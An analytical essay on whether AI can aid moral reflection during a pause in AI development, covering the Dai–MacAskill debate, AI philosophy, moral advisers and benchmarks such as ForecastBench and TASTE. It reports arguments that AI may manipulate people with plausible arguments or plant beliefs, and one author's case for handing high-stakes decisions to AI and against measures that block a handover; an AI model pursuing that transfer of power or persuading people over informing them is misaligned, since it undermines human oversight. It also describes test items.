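The calculation treats each month of a pause as equally valuable. MacAskill and Dai both reject that assumption, in opposite directions. Dai argued, in a discussion of an essay about priorities for the effective altruism movement, that several problems with AI might need a pause of decades. For example, people may have to understand consciousness before they can know how to treat AI systems. Defending people from manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, and work in comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, has taken decades or longer.

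MacAskill answered that short delays bring most of the benefit. He suggested that the value of slowing an intelligence explosion grows at most logarithmically with its length. If the growth is logarithmic, each doubling adds the same value, so stretching the explosion from six months to a year would help as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He suspects that the early gains are larger still, because more work on a problem adds nothing once somebody has solved it, and because even a short delay keeps people from being surprised.

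Dai replied that this changes when people must solve several problems and failing at any one spoils the result. He gave the example of the function f(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) and its fourth power. If *x* is the number of extra years, f(*x*) can stand for the chance of solving one problem. It starts at 50%, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. The fourth power is then the chance of solving four such problems, if their outcomes are independent.

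| Extra years | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four | Gain over the last ten years, one problem | Gain over the last ten years, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | – | – |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 20 | 88% | 59% | 13 points | 27 points |
| 30 | 94% | 77% | 6 points | 19 points |
| 40 | 97% | 88% | 3 points | 11 points |

With a single problem, each decade adds half as much to the chance of success as the one before, but with four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first. With four, the first year raises the chance of complete success by about 1.8 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by 2.9. This is because progress on one problem adds little to the chance of complete success while the other three are likely to go unsolved, and adds more as their chances improve.

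On Dai's numbers, the increasing returns do not last long, and returns diminish again after the tenth year. The increase lasts longer if there are more problems. With eight problems, the chance of solving them all is 0.4% at the start, 10% after ten years and 34% after twenty, so the second decade adds about two and a half times as much as the first. Dai offered the functions as an illustration of how the shape of returns can change. He claimed only that having several problems could make returns increase, or at least diminish less quickly.

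MacAskill could object to multiplying the chances of solving each problem. He had asked why Dai wanted to solve the problems or reduce them to an acceptable level, when any reduction in harm is worth having. If people can solve three problems out of four and still keep most of the value of the future, multiplying the chances exaggerates the loss from failing to solve the fourth. Dai assumes that one serious mistake could lose most of that value. A law that gave AI systems too many property rights might be such a mistake if the systems' owners were wealthy enough to block its repeal, but not if a later parliament could simply amend it.

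MacAskill and Dai may also be assuming different rates of progress. MacAskill was writing about the length of an intelligence explosion, when very capable AI would be doing the research. In Dai's curve, the chance of failure on each problem halves every ten years, which is closer to the pace of human philosophy. If AI made work on all four problems ten times faster, one year would raise the chance of complete success from 6% to 32%, as much as ten years without AI. Short pauses would then achieve a lot, as MacAskill expects.

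How much AI helps depends on how many of the problems it speeds up. Suppose it makes work on three of them ten times faster and does nothing for the fourth, which might be metaphilosophy. After five years, the chance of solving all four is about 62%, compared with 94% if AI had helped with every one. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the fourth problem, so more AI progress on the other three would hardly help. People would need either a longer pause or an AI that was good at the fourth.

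Dai gave two further reasons why long pauses might bring increasing returns. Scientists might learn to enhance human intelligence, and each generation that grew up with the enhancement could work on the problems faster. Humanity might also reach the point where it understands enough to make a good decision about AI, such as keeping development paused until the risk is acceptable. The last stretch of work before that point would then be worth far more than any earlier work.

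### Months, decades and a permanent ban

How much people lose by pausing before AI can help more depends heavily on the pause's length. A few months leave them little time to make up for what AI does not do. Sixty citizens could hear witnesses and finish a report on property law, but a country could barely begin to debate it, and philosophers would be unlikely to settle what kinds of being can have interests. If AI made reflection ten times faster, six months with it would achieve as much as five years without it. Davidson's case for waiting is therefore strongest when people can have only one short pause. The case would be much weaker if AI made only half the work ten times faster, because six months with it would then achieve as much as about eleven months without it.

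A pause lasting decades can make up for most of the speed that AI would add. If AI makes the work ten times faster, people can do as much in twenty years without it as in two years with it. They could read the four thousand letters to the panel themselves, train more philosophers, and try out a property law in one region before other regions copy it. Children could grow up with the question and see it differently from their parents. People would also still have some help from AI during the pause, since most proposals leave existing models in use.

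Even decades of thought without AI might not produce the forecasts and objections that are beyond human ability, and so long a pause would have drawbacks. Many people would die before they could benefit from whatever medicine more advanced AI might have brought, and governments would have to maintain the agreement through many elections and changes of leader. As MacAskill said, extending a halt from ten years to twenty is much harder than from six months to a year, so anyone who relies on decades of unaided thought also has to explain how the pause would last that long.

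In the extreme case of a permanent ban, speed would not matter, because people would have as long as civilisation lasts. They would have time to work out anything that humans can eventually solve without AI, and on Dai's curve the chance of success would approach 100% for four problems as well as for one. They would permanently lose only the AI help that no amount of human thought could replace, and nobody knows how much that is. For example, if people alone could never discover whether an AI system has feelings, a permanent ban might leave the question open forever. But the ban would also make the question less pressing, since nobody would build the more advanced systems to which it might apply.

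A permanent ban also decides in advance a question that people might want to settle through moral reflection. If they concluded after a thousand years of reflection that they should build superintelligence, the ban would be a case of lock-in unless they could lift it, in which case it would have been a very long pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that a moratorium presented as brief could become a permanent ban without anybody choosing one. Conditions for ending a pause, like those in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, give some protection against that if people can still do the research needed to meet them.

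## Arguments that AI help is least reliable on moral questions

Delaying a pause makes sense only if AI becomes good at the work moral reflection requires. Davidson expects that it will. Dai fears that moral philosophy and long-range strategy will be among the last things AI masters, and that in the meantime AI could make people worse at both. If Dai is right, premise 1 fails for the questions that most need the extra time, even if AI sorts letters and writes software well.

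### Why hard-to-check questions may come last

Dai argues that models need either a great many good examples or practice with feedback that is fast and easy to get. Software offers both, because programmers have published huge amounts of working code and a computer can test a new program in seconds. Philosophy offers little of either. There is no test for whether a model's argument about AI property is good, for example. Strategic plans do get feedback eventually, but it can take decades.

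In a 2024 essay, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands. At the time, image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often gave people four or six fingers, because their training data contained few clear pictures of hands and many tiny or half-hidden ones. Dai saw the same problem in philosophy, where good work is scarce and a lot of unhelpful writing is also called philosophy. Developers could fix hands because they could photograph more of them, they knew how hands work, and anyone can count fingers. Philosophers, however, can't quickly produce more good philosophy, don't fully understand what makes it good, and can't easily tell how well a model is doing. Dai later added that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect when mistakes are so easy to see.

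A commenter replied that AI might become good at philosophy anyway, from the existing literature and from people rating its answers. If it didn't, the commenter argued, people would notice and wouldn't give it power, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. That comparison is somewhat too optimistic, because a trained reader can point to the faulty step in a bad proof, while trained readers may disagree about whether a bad moral argument has anything wrong with it. The commenter saw this difficulty but thought it was a general one, since a bad economic policy can also look good. Dai answered that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He said he was "pretty uncertain" about many of the commenter's other questions, and that so much uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk.

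Feedback on persuasion, by contrast, is plentiful. Developers can find out within minutes whether users liked a model's moral argument, but they can't easily find out whether it is sound. This helps explain Dai's fear that AI will get better at producing plausible ideas, and at convincing people of them, before it gets better at finding true ones. People would then have to assess those ideas with the same weak judgement that made them want help. He argues that AI could then slow philosophy and strategy in absolute terms, not only relative to science.

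Part of the trouble would be the number of arguments. Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies, which grows exponentially, and nobody knows how far one has to follow it to reach an answer. If every point in the debate about AI property drew three replies, the tree would have about 89,000 points after ten rounds. If the sixty panel members divided these up and spent five minutes on each, they would need about three weeks of full-time reading. After fifteen rounds there would be 21.5 million points, which would take them more than fourteen years. So somebody has to choose which branches to follow, and that takes the kind of judgement that is in doubt. Philosophers who have read the same literature already come to very different conclusions. Dai expects many people to give up and let the AI draw conclusions for them, especially if new technology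 keeps raising urgent questions.

These arguments count more against AI verdicts than against AI suggestions, because people can often recognise a good objection they would never have thought of. A panel member who hears that companies own property without feeling anything can see why that matters, whoever pointed it out. But a model can still mislead people through its selection of objections. If it offers forty good objections to one side and three to the other, the members may judge each one correctly and still end up with a biased view of the question.

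### What solving metaphilosophy would change

People can let a computer do mathematics because they know what a proof is. Dai would like people to understand philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics or science. They could then aim AI training at the right thing and check whether it had worked.

Dai's earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why it is hard to manage without that understanding. He sees philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. It is slow, and nobody can tell when it has finished. He compares it to a theoretical computer that may revise its answer any number of times. The computer has solved the problem if its answer eventually stops changing and is correct, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final.

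Developers might try to train a model to imitate philosophers. Dai divides what philosophers do into three parts: they propose ideas and arguments, they evaluate them, and what they learn changes how they do both in future. A model might learn to evaluate from people's judgements, but it would have far fewer examples of people coming up with new ideas. It also could not observe how a philosopher's thinking changes, because the literature may record that she gave up a view but not the years of thought that came before. Dai worries that a system that had learned only to evaluate, and then searched for whatever scored highest, could end in disaster.

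A commenter on that essay was more hopeful, suggesting that developers could build many models of philosophical reasoning and improve them until they agreed with one another and with human reasoning held out as a test. Dai thought this much riskier than understanding philosophy first, because all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had yet noticed. For instance, models that agreed about every property dispute in the law reports might all misjudge a case in which the owner can make a thousand copies of itself.

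### Dai's list of human flaws

Better AI would not be enough if people remained bad at using it. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai lists eight human flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence:

- People have no workable moral framework, since all the main theories have serious problems.
- They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy.
- They don't realise how bad they are at these, and act on ambitious plans anyway.
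- They treat morality partly as a competition for status, and in most places careful thought wins them none.
- They care a great deal about power and rank, which not everyone can have, but hardly ever discuss this when they plan for the future.
- Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead them astray.
- They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle.
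- They underestimate how flawed they are and how the problems interlock, so they put too much faith in partial solutions.

Several of these could make AI help harmful to the people who use it. Panel members who want to look clever or virtuous can ask a model for arguments that help them do so. They are unlikely to admit this motive because, as Dai notes elsewhere, talking about status generally hurts the speaker's own.

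Ord was sympathetic, but he said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. His objection is fair, because we have no better philosophers to compare humans with. Ord is also encouraged by three thousand years of progress, often made by a few scattered people in difficult circumstances. Dai is hopeful for much the same reason, although he finds the progress mysterious. If people made this progress despite all eight flaws, the flaws may slow reflection without preventing it.

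Some of these flaws also seem easier to fix than Dai suggests. A forecasting tool that tracked people's accuracy could teach them how overconfident they are about events over the next few years, though a similar tool for ethics is much harder to imagine. Another commenter thought Dai had left out the most important flaw, that people coordinate badly on a large scale. Dai had mentioned it, but only as one of the flaws his list doesn't cover.

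### Thought without a laboratory

Davidson was optimistic partly because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. He also thought AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy so far.

Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought) makes a fuller case for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?* He points out that people know many things they cannot check, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every sign of great age. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction rather than getting such questions right, and the ability to reason about philosophy arose as a by-product. If that could happen by accident, he argues, developers who aim at it ought to do better.

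Not having to wait for experiments could make AI philosophy faster, but it wouldn't make it better, because experiments also show scientists when they are wrong. Without that check, an AI could do a thousand years' worth of thinking and not discover its mistakes. Mathematicians also work without experiments, but they can prove their claims, and moral philosophers usually can't.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two schemes for making AI good at moral philosophy. In one, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they like the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, and each new generation then grades the next. People can often recognise better philosophy than they could write themselves, and the scheme relies on this. But every generation passes its mistakes on to the next. If each had a 95% chance of grading its successor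 well, ten in a row would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AI systems could evaluate one another as well as the ladder requires.

Carl Shulman's plan avoids that chain of graders. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, then ask the best performer the questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog finds this the most promising plan, but he concedes that the best rules for physics may not be the best for ethics, where an excellent reasoner with bad starting intuitions could stay wrong. The plan also requires superintelligence, so it doesn't help anyone who, like Ord, wants the reflection to come first.

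He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks current models are worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates, which tests of AI skill can partly check.

Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did, and will probably speed up its progress significantly. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) noted that philosophers had spent the past year discussing colleagues who embrace AI in their research. These philosophers' enthusiasm shows that AI is useful for writing philosophy, but to judge whether it makes the philosophy better, they would have to rely on the field's usual standards, which are disputed.

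### Better than the leaders who would otherwise decide

AI can be worth listening to without matching an ideal philosopher. If AI develops quickly, presidents and company heads will make the biggest decisions, perhaps within months, and few of them will consult a philosopher first. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, because AI could surpass them in virtue, intelligence and speed. He would already generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if the model were coherent enough for the job. Every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and he would find it very suspicious if the present one were the exception. MacAskill starts from the same observation and concludes that people should think for a very long time.

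Under the proposal, people would need strong evidence before the handover that the AIs have no hidden aims. The AIs' preferences would have to be stable but open to good arguments, and the AIs would have to prove themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company. They would also have to be good at philosophy, which Bentham's Bulldog suggests checking with benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers. This last condition raises Dai's problem again, which would be much less worrying if philosophers could reliably recognise an AI that was better at moral philosophy than they are.

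The comparison with actual leaders is partly persuasive, because a president who asks a decent model for objections before signing a treaty will probably do better than one who asks nobody. But Dai pointed out that AIs may give different people different answers, and wondered what Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy. Powerful people can choose their advisers, and those who most need to hear objections may choose a model that never offers any.

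Even Dai would want AI advice if there were no pause, especially on strategy. He suggested asking a strategically competent AI what questions people should ask it. Decision-makers and the public would still have to see the answers and trust them, and he expects that to be a problem in itself.

A pause is also meant to give people more time to deliberate. If AI judges better than a leader in a hurry, that is a good reason to use it in an emergency, but little reason to think it judges better than sixty citizens with a year to deliberate.

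Bentham's Bulldog likens handing power to AI to electing representatives. Voters can remove a representative, but it is unclear whether people could take power back from AI. His interview with Forethought covered whether people should keep the option of taking it back or "tie ourselves to the mast". He says his arguments should make people somewhat worried about short-term actions to prevent a handover, because such actions make a handover less likely ever to happen. A strict pause might be one such action.

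### Familiar problems and new ones

In the forum discussion with Dai and MacAskill, one participant sketched an argument for trusting AI with unfamiliar problems if it comes to match the best human philosophers on all the problems they know. On this argument, the conclusions human philosophers would reach are not special, and humans are, if anything, more likely to make random mistakes. If such an AI disagreed with them about something new, there would therefore be no reason to assume that the AI was wrong.

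Dai's remarks lend this some support, since he stresses how differently philosophers judge the same arguments. But it matters how the AI came to match the philosophers. Two students can get the same mark on last year's exam, one by understanding the subject and the other by memorising answers, and do very differently on this year's. Dai thinks people can sometimes notice that a case is unlike any they have met, feel confused and slow down. The machine-learning systems he had in mind when he wrote about metaphilosophy extrapolated almost at random. Current models are far better, but good answers to familiar problems do not show whether a model would detect an unfamiliar one. Similar concerns may be why Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks the topic deserves its own essay in a series on controlling AI.

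Random mistakes are also easier to correct than systematic ones, because philosophers who err in different directions can correct each other. If thousands of copies of one model all err in the same direction, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. An AI could therefore be right more often than any single philosopher and still be a worse guide than a community of philosophers who disagree.

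### Advisers that recommend and advisers that question

Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisers, AI systems that help people make moral decisions, well before chatbots became popular. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares the main designs.

In 2018 Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an AI adviser that would recommend what to do. Moral experts would build in some basic limits, and each user would choose a framework of values within them. The AI would then gather information, warn the user about biases, and recommend whatever best fits the chosen values. For instance, someone who gives to a charity because its cause is moving might learn that the money would do more good elsewhere. Landes and colleagues object that such an adviser never questions the values themselves. People tend to think their values are better than other people's, so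 they may be too willing to obey a machine that applies their own.

In 2020, Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that asks questions and leaves the conclusion to the user. If a panel member favoured property rights for AI, the assistant would not tell her whether she was right. It might ask whether she would give the same rights to a system without interests, and who should pay if an AI that owned property went bankrupt.

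One reason to prefer questions is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. She argues that moral skill takes enough practice under the right conditions. People who let a machine settle their moral problems may get worse at settling them, just as people who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. Being unable to read a map is not a serious problem if the navigation works, but Vallor thinks moral skill matters in itself. In her view, people who could not act justly or compassionately without a machine would be diminished even if they always did the right thing.

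Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with rain. One person can tell another that it is raining, or can point at the window. Pointing gives the other person a reason of her own, which doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. They want moral advisers to show people reasons in the same way, and they cite other philosophers to explain why. Hills argues that understanding why an act is wrong lets a person deal with new cases, which accepting on authority that it is wrong does not. Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to think for themselves, because a community where everyone does so is more likely to find the truth than one that follows an authority. On this view, people who merely defer are free-riding on everyone else's thinking.

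Pointing works even when the person doing it knows nothing. In another of their examples, a colleague always jokes that a biologist has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. Nobody has to trust an adviser that only prompts people to think, but this protects it only partly from Dai's argument. The biologist could check her statistics, while a panel member who gets a clever but misleading question about what AI systems want has only her own judgement to protect her. A long enough series of such questions can steer her as surely as a recommendation.

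Deskilling is a prediction, and AI could have the opposite effect. Professional Go players improved after they saw how AI programs play, and Landes and colleagues think AI might similarly show people new ways of thinking about morality. Go players, though, find out at the end of each game whether a new idea worked. Deference is also useful because it lets people learn things they could never work out for themselves.

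The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, model a related choice for junior researchers. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed today, but researchers acquire skill only by working without it. They choose between a quick project and a slow one that pays more later. Resisting temptation costs them

*α* × (*τ* − *r*)²,

where *r* is what the chosen option pays now, *τ* is the most that any available option would pay now, and *α* is how hard they find self-control. AI raises *τ*, so patience becomes more costly even for a researcher who never uses AI.

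Suppose a researcher succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. Success is worth 1 immediately on a quick project and 1.5 in today's terms on a slow one, and *α* is 1. Without AI, the quick project is worth 0.40 and the slow one is worth 0.60 minus a penalty of 0.16, or 0.44, so the researcher picks the slow one. Once AI is available, the penalty for doing the slow project unaided rises to 0.64, and the project's value falls to −0.04. The value of doing the quick project unaided falls to 0.24, so a researcher who continues to work alone will now choose the quick one. In other cases, AI leads researchers in the model to acquire skill that they would otherwise have done without. The model describes research, not ethics, but an instant moral verdict could tempt people in much the same way.

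### Whether a machine's conclusion has the same standing

Suppose a reliable AI concludes that AI systems should own property only through a human trustee. The nature of moral truth partly determines whether the government should treat this conclusion as it would if the citizens' panel had reached it.

Some philosophers hold that people discover moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If so, who reaches a conclusion doesn't affect whether it is true. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared reflection to factoring an enormous number. After a hundred years of work, someone has found only the factors 2 and 7. An informant then names another factor. The person confirms it by division, and it would be silly to reject it because somebody else found it. Later the informant hypnotises the same person into believing that the factors are 2 and 2, and the person is grateful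 for that too. The person could detect the trick by dividing, but ethics has no equivalent check. People who accept an AI's moral conclusion may therefore be unable to tell a true belief from a planted one, unless they can follow the reasons or have other evidence that the AI is reliable.

The factoring comparison fails if people partly make their values by reflecting. Another commenter objected that a number has the same factors however one finds them, but on this view the goal is whatever the reflection produces, so there is no separate answer to get right. The result may also depend on accidents, such as whether someone reads Western or Eastern philosophy first. If there are several legitimate conclusions, an AI that picks one has made a choice that belonged to the people concerned.

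Bentham's Bulldog thinks the AI's job would be easier if there were no independent moral truths, because he regards what people would value after ideal reflection as a checkable fact about them. In that case, he would have AI act like a parliament. Suppose that, after reflection, half of all people would want the greatest total welfare, 30% would give priority to those who will exist anyway, and 20% would want to add new lives only above some level of welfare. The AI would then decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would.

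But predicting a decision is not the same as making it, just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. Suppose the sixty citizens would come to favour trustees after a year of discussion. Without that discussion, they do not yet favour trustees, and they could not explain the rule to their neighbours or adapt it to an unforeseen case. They could decide to adopt the AI's answer, but its standing would then come from their decision, and would depend on how freely they made it and how well they understood it.

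The value of a pause also depends on whether people discover moral truths or partly make their own values. If they discover them, a trustworthy AI could in principle do a century of moral reflection in a week, and people would lose little by letting it. If they partly make their values, they have to do some of the reflection themselves, and that takes as long as people take to change their minds, however fast the AI is.

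## Tests of AI skill in forecasting, argument and philosophy

If Dai is right that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick, models should be good at forecasting and worse at judging arguments and plans. Researchers have tested models working alone on all three tasks, and the results partly fit his prediction.

### Forecasts of the near future

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill on AI property an 80% chance of passing this year:

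- If the bill passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect an average of 0.16 by saying 80%, but 0.20 by saying 100%.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison between AI and top human forecasters. As Epoch AI describes it, models give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so they can't have learned the outcomes in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Software generates the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

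In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Most of the objections came from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter. Its essay *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and have not competed since. Brier scores on different questions are hard to compare because some events are much easier to predict than others. The institute corrects for differences in difficulty statistically, but the correction becomes less reliable as the human results get older.

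How well AI forecasts compared with humans also depends on the type of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) criticized people for citing a leaderboard made up entirely of database questions, where AI has its biggest advantage. Superforecasters still ranked first on the leaderboard that also included market questions. On the market questions, they scored 80.3 and the best AI scored 75.8 (higher is better).

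Even the market questions are hard to interpret, because forecasters see the current market price and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many forecasters did better than the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest, so matching superforecasters on these questions means being about as good as the market.

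The comparison sets a single model against the median forecast of a whole group, which favours people because individual errors partly cancel out in a median. A reader of the institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future* called this a bit unfair. A model that matches the median is therefore probably better than most of the group's members.

Other evidence puts AI slightly behind the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for the top professionals. He expected AI to catch up in about six months. His estimate assumed that specialised software puts forecasting systems nine months ahead of the models they are built on. That figure was nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too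 low. A few top superforecasters told him they were no longer confident that they could beat AI.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, was more sceptical about earlier claims of parity. A system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 on two rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The gap is tiny, about the same as between always giving 67.1% and always giving 66.7% to the actual outcome. The events were also in the past, so the system's web searches could find pages that revealed the outcome, and its developers found such leaks in 1.65% of the search results. They also tested it on 64 prediction markets that were still open, but these were too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market. The review noted that claims of parity contradicted the standings at the time on ForecastBench and in FutureEval, a contest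 for AI forecasters on the website Metaculus.

The disagreement over whether AI is level with superforecasters or just behind them is now about a small margin and a few months. That difference hardly matters to a citizens' panel that could never hire a team of superforecasters.

### From next month to thirty years

The panel's question about AI owners is much harder. Suppose AI systems start with a thousandth as much capital as everybody else combined, and this ratio grows by 20% a year. After thirty years they would own about 19% of all capital. They would own only 6% if the ratio grew by 15% a year, and 45% if it grew by 25%. But after one year, the three shares would be 0.115%, 0.120% and 0.125%. A forecaster who couldn't tell these apart might still have an excellent record on short-term questions and be badly wrong about the country in thirty years.

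Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, so ForecastBench gives the panel little reason to prefer either people or AI for the thirty-year forecast.

The panel needs to compare what would happen if the law let AI systems own property with what would happen if it didn't. The country will adopt only one of those laws, so nobody can score the forecast for the other, however long they wait.

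Short-range forecasts can still help if the panel breaks the big question into smaller ones that resolve sooner. It could ask whether any country will let an AI system open a bank account within a year, or whether AI-managed investment funds will outperform other funds over the next two years. The panel could use the answers to judge which growth rate looks most plausible and, if it meets again, to see which of its assumptions have already failed. Somebody still has to choose the smaller questions and decide how much each one bears on the big question, and a Brier score doesn't measure how well they do that.

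### Judging arguments

To map the arguments in the panel's four thousand letters, AI has to recognise which objections succeed. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They used what they call conceptual questions, whose answers are hard to check but on which people can still make progress by debating.

The researchers had no agreed answers to grade against, so they rated arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most total welfare, may still agree about how good a particular objection to it is. For example, some critics object that the theory breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. That objection is sensible in general but nearly irrelevant if the defender has already limited the theory to finite cases.

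The first version of the dataset has 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, politics, the mind and AI safety. Experts rated the critiques on several criteria, including how central the attacked point was to the text, how well the attack succeeded, whether the critique's claims were correct, and how good it was overall.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion purely from facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This plausible objection fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the model Claude Opus 4 gave it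 0.9 and called it excellent.

A better critique, which the experts scored between 0.95 and 1, attacks the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is already a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call the model's mistake fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing a model some worked examples first made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

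This kind of error matters for the panel because the bad critique is short, clear and addresses the right point. A model that judged the letters the same way would put such objections near the top of its map, where hurried members would be most likely to rely on them.

To compare models, the researchers had them rate critiques of the same text and checked whether the ratings put each pair in the same order as the expert's. A wrong order counted more the further apart the expert had rated the two critiques. GPT-5, the best of the models from mid-2025 or earlier, had an average error of 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 for random ratings. GPT-4o's average error was 0.146.

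Some of that success may have come from recognising writing style rather than judging arguments, because the dataset's model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. The comparison also relied on the ratings of one person, Emery Cooper, although other experts had rated some of the critiques.

Using more computation on each question, which can help greatly in mathematics, made little difference here. With extended reasoning before the answer, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well.

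Newer models are much better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests into one score. Judging arguments counts for 60% of the score and is tested on a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments.

Another 20% measures consistency. If a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, it should not give a higher chance that this claim and another are both true. Such contradictions are useful evidence because researchers can find them without knowing the right answer. Consistency is far from enough, though, since a model's answers could be perfectly consistent and still mistaken.

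The remaining 20% comes from questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice. They cover situations such as a model dealing with a near copy of itself. These questions have correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The researchers left out 130 questions about the model's own preferences in such situations.

The best model overall, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on a scale where random guessing gets 0. The researchers estimate that the highest realistic score is about 91, because human ratings of arguments are too noisy to match perfectly. They expect even an ideal model to score about 85 on the part of the test that uses those ratings.

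Opus 5's published total of 73.6 also implies a minimum score for judging arguments. Full marks on consistency and decision theory would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 would still need at least 56 out of 100 on arguments to reach that total. A score of 56 is about two thirds of the way from guessing to the realistic maximum.

Bentham's Bulldog could be right to place current models between undergraduates and doctoral students, but these tests can't confirm it because they compare models with experts, not students. They also measure only how well a model judges arguments. The researchers have a method for scoring the arguments that models write, in which a second model rates them after seeing how experts rated similar ones. The index does not yet include those scores.

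### Judging research proposals

Long-range strategy requires people to judge which plans are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. *TASTE*, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton released in August 2026, tests a version of this skill by having models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. They then recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

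Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when the researcher giving the preference was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only for pairs that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other experienced researchers would match the preferred choice 77% of the time.

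The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Even 60% is close to what luck could produce, since random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all nineteen models tested had guessed independently, there would have been nearly a 40% chance that at least one did about as well as Fable 5. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

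Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). The other two models scored near chance.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Showing models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others, and often led them to rely on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

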